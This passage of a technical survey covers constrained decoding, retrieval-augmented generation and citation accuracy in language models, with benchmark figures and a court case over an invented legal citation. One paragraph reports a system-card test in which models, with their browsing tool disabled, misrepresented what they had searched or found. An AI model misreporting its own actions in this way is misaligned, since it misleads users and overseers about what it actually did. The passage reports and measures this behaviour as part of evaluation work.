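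Deciding whether a partial text can be completed is infeasible for some rules, as with the Boolean circuits in the first section. Fast methods exist for context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets and the syntax of most programming languages. Types, the rules about which kinds of value an operation accepts, require more work. For example, if a TypeScript program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string, Mündler and colleagues' checker searches for operations that turn a number into a string. It permits `.toString()` but blocks a comma. It also blocks the letters that would turn `num` into `number`, because the program has declared no variable of that name.

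In their tests on open-weight models, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and the rest were syntax errors. Masking by type cut compilation errors by more than half when models wrote or translated programs. The number of programs that did what the user asked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, because a well-typed program can still compute the wrong thing. When the task was to repair code that did not compile, that number rose by 37% on average. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints help small models more than large ones, provided that the constraint fits the target code.

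If the checker is right and the model reaches the end-of-text marker, the output is guaranteed to be well formed. But the model may not reach the marker, because it can keep opening brackets, each of which is allowed, until it hits a length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 95% of masked JSON outputs were valid within 128 tokens.

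They remove this failure for constraints that a finite automaton can express. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one token at a time and accepts it if it stops in certain states. The software works backwards from those states to find which states can still reach one of them in the remaining steps, then masks every token that leads to any other state. In their tests, all outputs were valid, and generation was 10% slower than with no constraint, while ordinary masking made it 8% slower.

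### How masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

A mask checks whether a permitted ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model starts with token a with probability 0.9 and token b with probability 0.1. Without the mask, it would reach a permitted ending with probability 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Product | Share under masking | Share among permitted strings |
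|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a permitted string, so the mask blocks neither, and the output starts with `a` 90% of the time. The last column shows the result of conditioning on the whole string being permitted, which keeps the model's own distribution over complete strings but removes the forbidden ones. Rejection sampling, which draws freely and discards failures, gives these shares but needs about ten draws per success (1/0.099).

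*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact correction. If x is the text so far and v is a candidate token, then

p(v | x, permitted) = p(v | x) × h(xv)/h(x)

where h is the probability that the model, continuing freely, ends with a permitted string. For token a, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, or 0.09. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, point out that masking in effect replaces h by 1 wherever it is above zero. Calculating h exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible.

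Park and colleagues built a grammar to demonstrate the damage. It permits only the string 00000 and five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time without a constraint but only 30% of the time under the mask. The model starts with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forces it to write 00000.

The distortion is small when the model would probably follow the required format without the constraint. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. This is about 0.01 when α is 0.99 and 4.6 when α is 0.01. To reduce the distortion, the paper has the model write an unconstrained draft first, then write the constrained version with that draft in its context, which raises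 α.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and learns h from its own samples. After each sample, it goes back through the text, adds up the probability that the mask removed, and lowers its estimates of h to match. The estimates are never too low, but they converge to the true values only in the limit. After 2,000 samples per problem, ASAp was closer than masking to the target distribution on two of three kinds of task. It wrote correct programs 38% more often than masking on problems about bit operations, but 73% less often on the string-editing problems that both methods could solve. On one string-editing problem, the mask's bias happened to favor the most likely answer.

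Sequential Monte Carlo avoids learning h. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps several weighted partial texts, called particles. The method extends each particle under the mask and multiplies its weight by α for that step. It then resamples, copying high-weight particles and dropping low-weight ones.

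In the example above, suppose nine of ten particles start with a, and a single further token completes each string. The nine have a total weight of 9 × 0.01, or 0.09, and the one that starts with b has a weight of 0.9. The share of a is therefore 0.09/0.99, or 9%, which is correct. But there is a 35% chance that all ten particles start with a, and then reweighting cannot recover b. The method is exact only as the number of particles grows without limit.

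Weights can also include the results of checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token. Loula and colleagues ran tests with ten particles on four tasks. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecule design, where the score measures how closely a molecule resembles a drug.

| Task | Model alone | Masking | Masking and weights | Weights, resampling and extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
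| Inferring a planning goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Molecule design | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | 0.21 | no grammar used | no grammar used | 0.41 |
| Database queries in SQL | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Correcting the distortion accounts for over half of the improvement over masking in the SQL task. In goal inference and molecule design, it accounts for little or none of the improvement, and the extra checks contribute much more. Some of these checks use information that a grammar does not contain. For goal inference, the system simulates a plan already known to be correct. For data science, it runs the partial program on a test case.

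Newer methods need less computation. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) draws from the unmasked model and discards invalid outputs, but it records every forbidden continuation it finds and excludes it from later draws. Every accepted output, including the first, follows the exact conditional distribution. On the SQL benchmark Spider, the method used 1.11 draws per question and answered 57.8% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for masking. It works poorly when a model rarely writes a valid string unaided. On one task that required SQL test files, none of the exact methods obtained 100 valid files in 2,000 draws from the Qwen models.

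Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to predict h from the state of the parser, the program that tracks where a text stands in the grammar. They fit the model once per grammar, on 1,000 free samples. Because it only reweights tokens that the mask allows, outputs remain well formed. On 14 small grammars, its distribution was on average four to five times closer to the target than masking's, at nearly the same speed. But the correction has no proven error bound, and on one of four SQL queries plain masking was closer.

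Training can also adapt the model to the mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, and on two tasks a single pass by the trained model beat sampling methods that used ten particles. On one of these tasks, full sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, while greedy decoding (temperature 0) scored 0.339.

All the sampling corrections are meant to sample from the model's own distribution over permitted strings, so even a perfect correction preserves the model's factual errors. If a grammar permits only city names, exact conditioning still gives the wrong answer, Dar es Salaam, a probability of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53.

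### Masks made from lists of names

A grammar can also be a list of names, such as the entries in a knowledge base, the columns of a database or the functions a program may call. The software stores the list as a tree of tokens and masks every token that would not continue an entry on the list. If every entry is real, every name written under the mask exists. For the identity numbers in Guo and Li's experiments, a mask made from the official list would stop a model from writing a number that isn't on it, but the model could still attach a real number to the wrong person.

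Many outputs that satisfy a grammar can still be wrong. In Dang and colleagues' test on function calls, the grammar permitted only calls to the functions supplied with each question, with arguments of the right type. Every output satisfied it, but at best about 72% called the correct function with the correct arguments. In Loula and colleagues' SQL task, the grammar ensured that each column name existed in some table of the database, but a separate check had to establish that it belonged to the table in the query. Similar names add to the difficulty. One database in Özgü and colleagues' tests has columns called `Num_of_Audience` and `NumOfAudience`, and a mask allows either.

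Token-by-token masking can also turn an invented name into a real but irrelevant one. Suppose a model is about to cite a nonexistent book, "Coffee Exports of Tanzania", and the only listed title that begins with "Coffee Exports of" is "Coffee Exports of Kenya". After those three words, the mask forces the model to write "Kenya". A catalogue search would have exposed the invented title, but it won't catch this error because the Kenya book exists. Masks that restrict quotations to the text of a supplied document have the same weakness, since a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it.

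When the mask removes most of the probability, the software can treat that as a warning. If the model gave "Kenya" a probability of 0.001 before masking, for example, the software can abstain instead of printing the title. The list can also include an entry such as "none of these", which makes it possible to decline to answer again. That matters when the list is incomplete, because a mask made from a gazetteer without Dodoma gives the right answer a probability of zero.

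## Retrieval: generating from documents fetched for the question

Masking removes continuations from a model's distribution but adds no knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies missing facts by fetching documents for the question and placing them in the model's context.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under this name. Earlier systems such as REALM also paired a language model with a search component, but they only copied answers from the passages they found.

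### From question to answer

Lewis and colleagues' system worked in five steps. Later systems change the parts but mostly keep the steps.

1. Index: the software cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Query: another encoder turned the question into a vector of the same length.
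3. Rank: the software scored passages by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. It kept the few passages with the highest scores.
4. Place in context: it joined the passages to the question.
5. Generate: BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote the answer token by token.

Softmax turns the scores into weights. For example, three passages with scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 get weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The encoders learned from questions paired with passages that contain the answers, so a score measures how well a passage matches a question, not whether the passage is true or up to date.

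The probability of an answer is then a weighted sum over the retrieved documents:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

The formula is approximate because it leaves out every document the search did not return. The table applies it to a question about the capital of Tanzania, with invented numbers.

| Retrieved document | Weight | Chance of "Dodoma" given the document | Product |
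|---|---|---|---|
| Current encyclopedia page | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.582 |
| 1970 atlas | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Report on coffee exports | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 0.63, more than twice Dodoma's probability of 0.30 without documents, but 37% of draws still produce something else. The last factor in the formula is the model's ordinary distribution over continuations, with a document added to the context, so the final step is still sampling.

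Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence uses one document for a whole answer, as in the table. RAG-Token averages over the documents again at every token, so an answer can combine facts from several documents, including facts that don't belong together. Suppose two equally weighted passages describe different people with the same name, one born in 1931 in Arusha and the other in 1947 in Mwanza. If the model copies faithfully from each passage, RAG-Sequence gives a year and place from the same passage. RAG-Token picks the year and the place separately, so half of its answers, such as "1931 in Mwanza", match neither passage. Many current systems put all the passages into the context and leave the model to combine them.

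The 2020 system searched once, using the user's question. In many current systems, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes a loop in which the model samples its next action (search, reason, use another tool or stop) given everything in its working memory, then adds the result to that memory. The loop can answer questions that a single search cannot. To find the birthplace of an author's mother, for instance, the system may first have to find out who she was. But the model now samples its search decisions as well as its answer, and a mistaken conclusion from an early step stays in memory, where later steps can build on it.

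### Where the pipeline fails

A search cannot find a fact that is missing from the collection. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia has no results from later elections, and it does not contain the answer to "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", a question from one of the sets Lewis and colleagues used. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The best model in Roig's test usually detected such gaps when its documents were fairly short.

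The fact may also be in the collection without reaching the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about each day's BBC articles. Each answer was in a published article, so a chatbot that found the article could answer. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, failed retrieval caused 38.8% of the errors. Another 32.7% came from sources on the right topic that gave different details. The chatbots averaged 88% accuracy, so these two causes led to errors in roughly 5% and 4% of all answers. The split is approximate because three language models assigned the causes by majority vote.

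Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English pages reported different details from the Hindi articles.

A search can therefore run normally and contribute nothing. In the philosophical paper *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) calls this "decorative retrieval" and gives three technical causes. An outdated index returns a record from the wrong time, a passage break cuts a record in half, or a match on wording returns a passage that only resembles the answer.

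Even a relevant passage may not be enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be right, so the 1970 atlas is sufficient context for a question about Tanzania's capital.

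MuSiQue is a benchmark whose questions each require two to four linked facts. Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of its questions came with insufficient context to answer them. Across their tests, leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, mostly because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes by guessing between a few options. But they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

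The models also abstained less often overall when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents answered many of the questions. But Gemini had answered nothing without documents, so every wrong answer it gave with them was a new error.

When the context is insufficient, 35–62% of answers are still right, and a rule that always abstained in such cases would discard them. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised the share of right answers by 2–10% among the questions the models answered.

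Sources can also conflict or be false. If a search returns both the atlas and the encyclopedia page, the system needs a date or some other evidence to choose between them. If it returns only the atlas, the context contains no sign of a problem.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how false sources affect deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each task, they gave the agent access to one credible-looking document with a false conclusion, without publishing it on the web. On average, 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the document was present, and none did when it was absent. The document's rank in the search results made little difference.

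Three of the models that ran these agents had also helped to screen the documents, and all three had classified every document as misleading when asked to check each one separately. Recognizing a false document was therefore not enough to keep its conclusion out of a report. Instructions to verify evidence and a second agent that rechecked the finished report each lowered the rate, but neither brought it to zero. The 54.7% applies only when an agent encounters such a document, and the experiment does not estimate how often that happens on the open web.

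A model can also make the opposite error and answer from its training when a good passage contradicts that training. A passage shifts the model's probabilities but does not replace them. In the example, the encyclopedia page raises the probability of Dodoma from 0.30 to 0.97, which multiplies the odds by about 75. If the model had started at 0.01 and the page had the same effect on the odds, Dodoma would reach only 0.43. Lewis and colleagues saw their system draw on its training when it wrote about Ernest Hemingway. It relied on a particular document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* but not to finish it, and BART could complete the title without any document.

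A model can also reason wrongly from a passage that contains enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found such errors in questions that required arithmetic or several linked facts, and concluded that better search alone would not solve the problem. Models are less likely to make these errors on simple look-ups. In the news test, chatbots that found a correct source almost always extracted the right answer.

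The remaining failure is that the model doesn't search, or answers as if a failed search had worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which testers disabled the model's browsing tool or made it return errors. They classified a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or found. By that definition, 61% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, were deceptive, compared with 11% from GPT-5's reasoning version.

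### Multiplying the stages

Several fairly reliable stages can make a much less reliable system. Suppose that, for a given set of questions:

- the system searches for 97% of them;
- the collection contains the answer to 95%;
- the search puts sufficient passages in the context for 90%;
- the passages are true for 98%;
- the model reads the passages correctly for 95%.

If the failures are independent, the share of questions that pass every stage is

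0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.77

Independence is a strong assumption, because an obscure question may well fail at several stages. Without it, the five rates give only a range for the share of questions that pass. If no question fails at more than one stage, the failure rates add up to 25%, and 75% of questions pass. If all the failures at the other four stages fall on questions that the search also misses, 90% pass. Developers can avoid the assumption by measuring each rate only on the questions that passed the earlier stages, which makes the product of the rates exact.

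The system's accuracy would be higher than 77%, because a model sometimes answers correctly after a stage has failed. If it does so for 40% of the remaining questions, accuracy is 86%. About nine of those 86 points come from answers the model got right through memory or luck, and an accuracy score does not separate these answers from those based on a passage.

### Why support is not truth

Let E be the evidence that someone has authorized for a question, such as a set of retrieved documents, and let E* be everything that permitted reasoning can derive from E. Karpowicz defines an answer as supported if every claim in it belongs to E*. Constructing E* doesn't involve checking claims against the world, so a claim can be supported, true, both or neither.

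Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the retrieved documents cover the country's population and largest cities but not its government. A model that answers "Canberra" is right, but the answer comes from its training and the documents don't support it. Karpowicz gives the opposite case, in which a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. The answer that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest is then supported but false, since water boils there at about 70°C.

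Rejecting "Canberra" as unsupported is still useful, because a model that goes beyond its documents will also do so when its memory is wrong. Karpowicz proves that a program can do this check if the answer has finitely many claims and the program can decide whether each one belongs to E*. A database with simple inference rules can meet the second condition, but no general procedure decides what follows from ordinary prose.

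*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) proposes a system to meet a similar requirement, called evidential closure. A model satisfies it if everything the model outputs is either a claim in its evidence or a paraphrase of one. The system collects evidence, learns which sentences mean the same thing, and then generates an answer. If the answer is a paraphrase of something in the evidence, the system prints it, and otherwise it prints "I don't know". Bouyamourn proves that the output is faithful to the evidence if the system has learned the paraphrases correctly, and that it is true if the evidence is also true.

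Ordinary retrieval lacks the comparison at the end, so it makes supported answers more probable but doesn't reject unsupported ones. The comparison is also hard to get right, because sentences with similar wording can differ in meaning. "Dar es Salaam was the capital of Tanzania" and "Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania" differ by one word, and only the first is true.

Evidential closure is stricter than Karpowicz's definition. If one document states that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma and another that Dodoma is in the center of the country, it follows that the capital is in the center of the country, so this claim belongs to E*. But the claim paraphrases neither statement, so Bouyamourn's system would print "I don't know". Bouyamourn acknowledges that such a system can output only what it can verify, which may be much less than a language model has learned.

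Both definitions take the evidence as given. Reynolds asks whether a system can detect and repair a new error, an ability the paper calls corrective control. ("Grounding" in the paper's title means a connection between a model's representations and the world, not support from documents.) Suppose a country moves its capital. Corrective control then has five conditions:

- News of the move has to reach the system, for example through an updated index.
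- The system has to register that the news conflicts with its answer.
- The source it checks against must not simply repeat the original error, as an atlas copied from an older atlas would.
- The conflict has to be specific enough to show what needs to change.
- The system has to change the answer in time.

Retrieval from an up-to-date collection can meet the condition about news reaching the system, but the other conditions depend on what the system does with the documents it retrieves. Retrieval from the 1970 atlas does not meet even that condition. Reynolds offers the account as a source of testable predictions. One is that retrieval should help a model with facts someone has recorded, but leave it weak on questions that require a new measurement or experiment.

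### Accuracy with and without search

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system answered 44.5% of questions correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark. T5-11B, a much larger model without retrieval, answered 34.5% correctly. Replacing the retrieval system's index also updated its knowledge without further training.

Retrieving from a specialist collection does not guarantee accurate answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested that year's legal research tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Westlaw, along with GPT-4, on more than 200 legal queries. It counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Westlaw's tool answered accurately 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

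In August 2025, OpenAI published error rates for four models with browsing enabled, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. In the table, gpt-5-main succeeds GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking succeeds o3.

| Model, with browsing | Share of claims that were incorrect | Share of responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
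| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

All four models could search, so the improvement came from the models and how they used search. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model graded the claims, and human raters agreed with it on 75% of them. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. The gap between 40% and 4.5% does not measure the benefit of browsing, because SimpleQA's questions are much harder than typical ChatGPT prompts. On two public sets of open-ended factual prompts, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without browsing.

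The February 2026 news test compares the same chatbots with and without search on the same kind of question. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so even without search the chatbots could often infer a likely answer from background knowledge. In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The small differences at the top mean little, particularly because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions.

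These scores probably overstate how well the chatbots handle news in ordinary use. BBC articles are easy to find on the web, and users rarely supply five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day follow-up, accuracy fell by 11–13 points for the best systems and 16–17 on average.

False details in the question caused more errors. The researchers changed one fact in each question, as a user might by misremembering it, and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Accuracy ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A chatbot that is good at finding news can therefore still fail to correct a user who has the story slightly wrong.

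### What retrieval would guarantee if every stage worked

If every passage that an answer relies on is true and current, and every claim in the answer follows from those passages, then every claim is true. This guarantee holds for every output that meets both conditions, but retrieval doesn't ensure that the passages are true and current or that the model's claims follow from them.

The other stages determine whether the system can answer. If it does not search, or if the search misses the passage, a model that keeps strictly to its documents has to abstain. In the terms used for verifiers, a poor search should make the system less complete but leave it sound. In practice, Joren and colleagues found that models often answer even when the passages are insufficient, so a failed search can lead to a false statement.

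Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others.

| Stage | What has to hold | How far a system can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | A search takes place | Fully, by requiring a search or reading the log |
| Collection | It contains the answer | Only where someone maintains a complete list, such as an official register |
| Retrieval | The right passage reaches the context | On test questions with known passages, but not directly on a new question |
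| Sufficiency | The passages settle the question | With a classifier; the best one that Joren and colleagues tested was right on 93% of 115 difficult cases |
| Sources | The passages are true and current | Dates and origins are often checkable; truth requires independent evidence |
| Generation | Every claim follows from the passages | From the answer and passages alone, but usually with a fallible judge |

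Labelled examples can also give a statistical bound on the error rate of the whole pipeline, under assumptions about future questions.

Another approach leaves part of the checking to the reader. Karpowicz considers a system that displays the retrieved passages word for word before a model summarizes them. The model cannot alter the displayed passages, so a reader who understands them can notice when the summary goes beyond them, but not when the search missed a passage.

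## Citations: whether the source exists and supports the claim

Showing whole passages takes up space, so most systems give citations instead. A citation attaches a source to a sentence, usually as a link or reference, and leaves the reader to look it up. Judging a citation means answering four questions.

| Question | Can a program settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, if there is a complete register to search. Web links are harder, because real pages disappear. |
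| Does the source contain the passage? | Yes, for a word-for-word quotation from a text the program can read. A paraphrase gives it nothing to match. |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | Not in general. Someone, or some model, has to judge what the passage means. |
| Did the model use the passage to form the sentence? | Not from the answer alone. It takes experiments on the system that wrote the answer. |

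A citation that passes all four can still lead to a false statement, as the 1970 atlas does for Tanzania's capital.

### A prosecution that relied on a nonexistent case

The High Court in London dealt with a citation of this kind in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided on 29 October 2026. The claimant, a boy of 14, challenged the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to keep prosecuting him for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision cited a 2024 judgment called *R v J* three times. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that both sides agreed no such judgment exists.

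A search of a case-law database would have shown that the case the prosecutor relied on did not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days after the prosecutor made it. The boy's lawyers found the error only when the CPS disclosed the record, more than five months later.

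The prosecutor then explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. That case exists, but the boy's lawyers argued that it does not contain the legal propositions in the record. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that it made no difference to the outcome. What mattered to them was whether the propositions were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others, so they found no error in the propositions even though the citation was invented.

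The judgment does not mention AI or explain where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that it understood an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet.

### Dead links and invented links

A program can test a link by requesting the page. If the request fails, the page may have disappeared or may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes these cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classifies a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it has none.

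Researchers examined about 23,000 links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which answered questions from the same set of 100. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% appeared to be invented. Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of each and cited 113 pages per question. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead but only 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of its dead links had once worked. For four other OpenAI models, a web archive had no copy of any dead link. This suggests that those models composed some addresses instead of copying them from search results, although each model supplied only 296 to 402 links.

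Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds. But they also count a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it, so the rates could be too high.

The researchers then gave three models a link checker and let them replace bad links before finishing their answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. In a sample of 600 unclassified links, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

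A stricter design would use a mask, like those for lists of names, to let the model cite only pages in the system's fetch log. Every cited page would then have existed when the system fetched it.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, separates citations to missing or wrong sources from citations to real sources that lack the claimed content. It uses 950 conversations, which open with questions about law, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and coding (200). The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

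In law, research and medicine, a judge model extracts claims, fetches the cited sources in full, and gives separate verdicts on whether each source exists (reference) and whether it supports the claim (content). A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. For example, one answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a factual benchmark, for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passed because the paper is real, but the content failed because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

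To limit costs, the researchers ran 100 conversations in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. The table gives the failure rates for research questions, the only field with a published breakdown by type of failure.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
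| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

With search, both models usually cited real papers with correct details, but the papers GPT-5.2 cited did not support its claims about half the time. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. This difference in sources probably explains part of the gap between the two models.

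The benchmark is designed to be hard. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Averaged over the four fields, search lowered the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. In law, however, GPT-5.2's rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). The averages include coding, which is scored differently because the judge looks for invented packages and functions and gives one verdict per answer.

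The judge is more reliable on references than on content. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on references and 88% on content. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time, so some of the judge's disagreement with them reflects hard cases.

Citation errors can also persist through a conversation, because the model's earlier text becomes part of its context. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

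### Citations in deep research reports

Deep research agents may cite dozens of pages in one report, so few readers will check them all. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, some released after those in *HalluHard*, on research queries that require several sources. Each time a sentence cited a page, their software checked whether the link worked. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for six of the models.

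| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link will therefore almost always find a relevant page, but relevance is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Newer models did not consistently score higher on support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

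Two features of the study make the exact rates uncertain. It used a set of 130 queries, but its reported success rates fit 30 queries per model better. The scoring rule also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a citation intended only for the last sentence could cause the earlier ones to count as failures.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. With at most two calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited sentences and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, support fell to 16.7% and 57.9%, although over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. More searching may still help a system find the right passage when a question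 requires several linked facts.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors to their origin in three open-source systems. These systems divide the work among agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers summarize web pages or extract snippets from them, researchers combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

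The method compares each agent's output with that agent's own input. It distinguishes four errors:

- the agent adds something its input does not support;
- it relies on input that carries no citation;
- it drops the citation;
- it keeps only some of the citations the sentence needs.

On 20 research tasks, Nvidia's AI-Q adequately supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% of those in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's. Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

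The orchestrator's share of the errors may be too high, because the trace works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first error it reaches, missing earlier errors in the same sentence. Tested separately, AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. All these labels came from a judge model, whose labels on 50 sentences matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

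### Checking support automatically

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether a sentence follows from a passage. Developers train it on passage-sentence pairs that people have labelled. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, used TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, to check answers sentence by sentence. A sentence counted as grounded if at least one document supported it. Human annotators agreed with its classifications in 82 of 100 cases.

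The rule misses sentences that combine facts from two documents, such as the earlier example that Tanzania's capital is in the center of the country.

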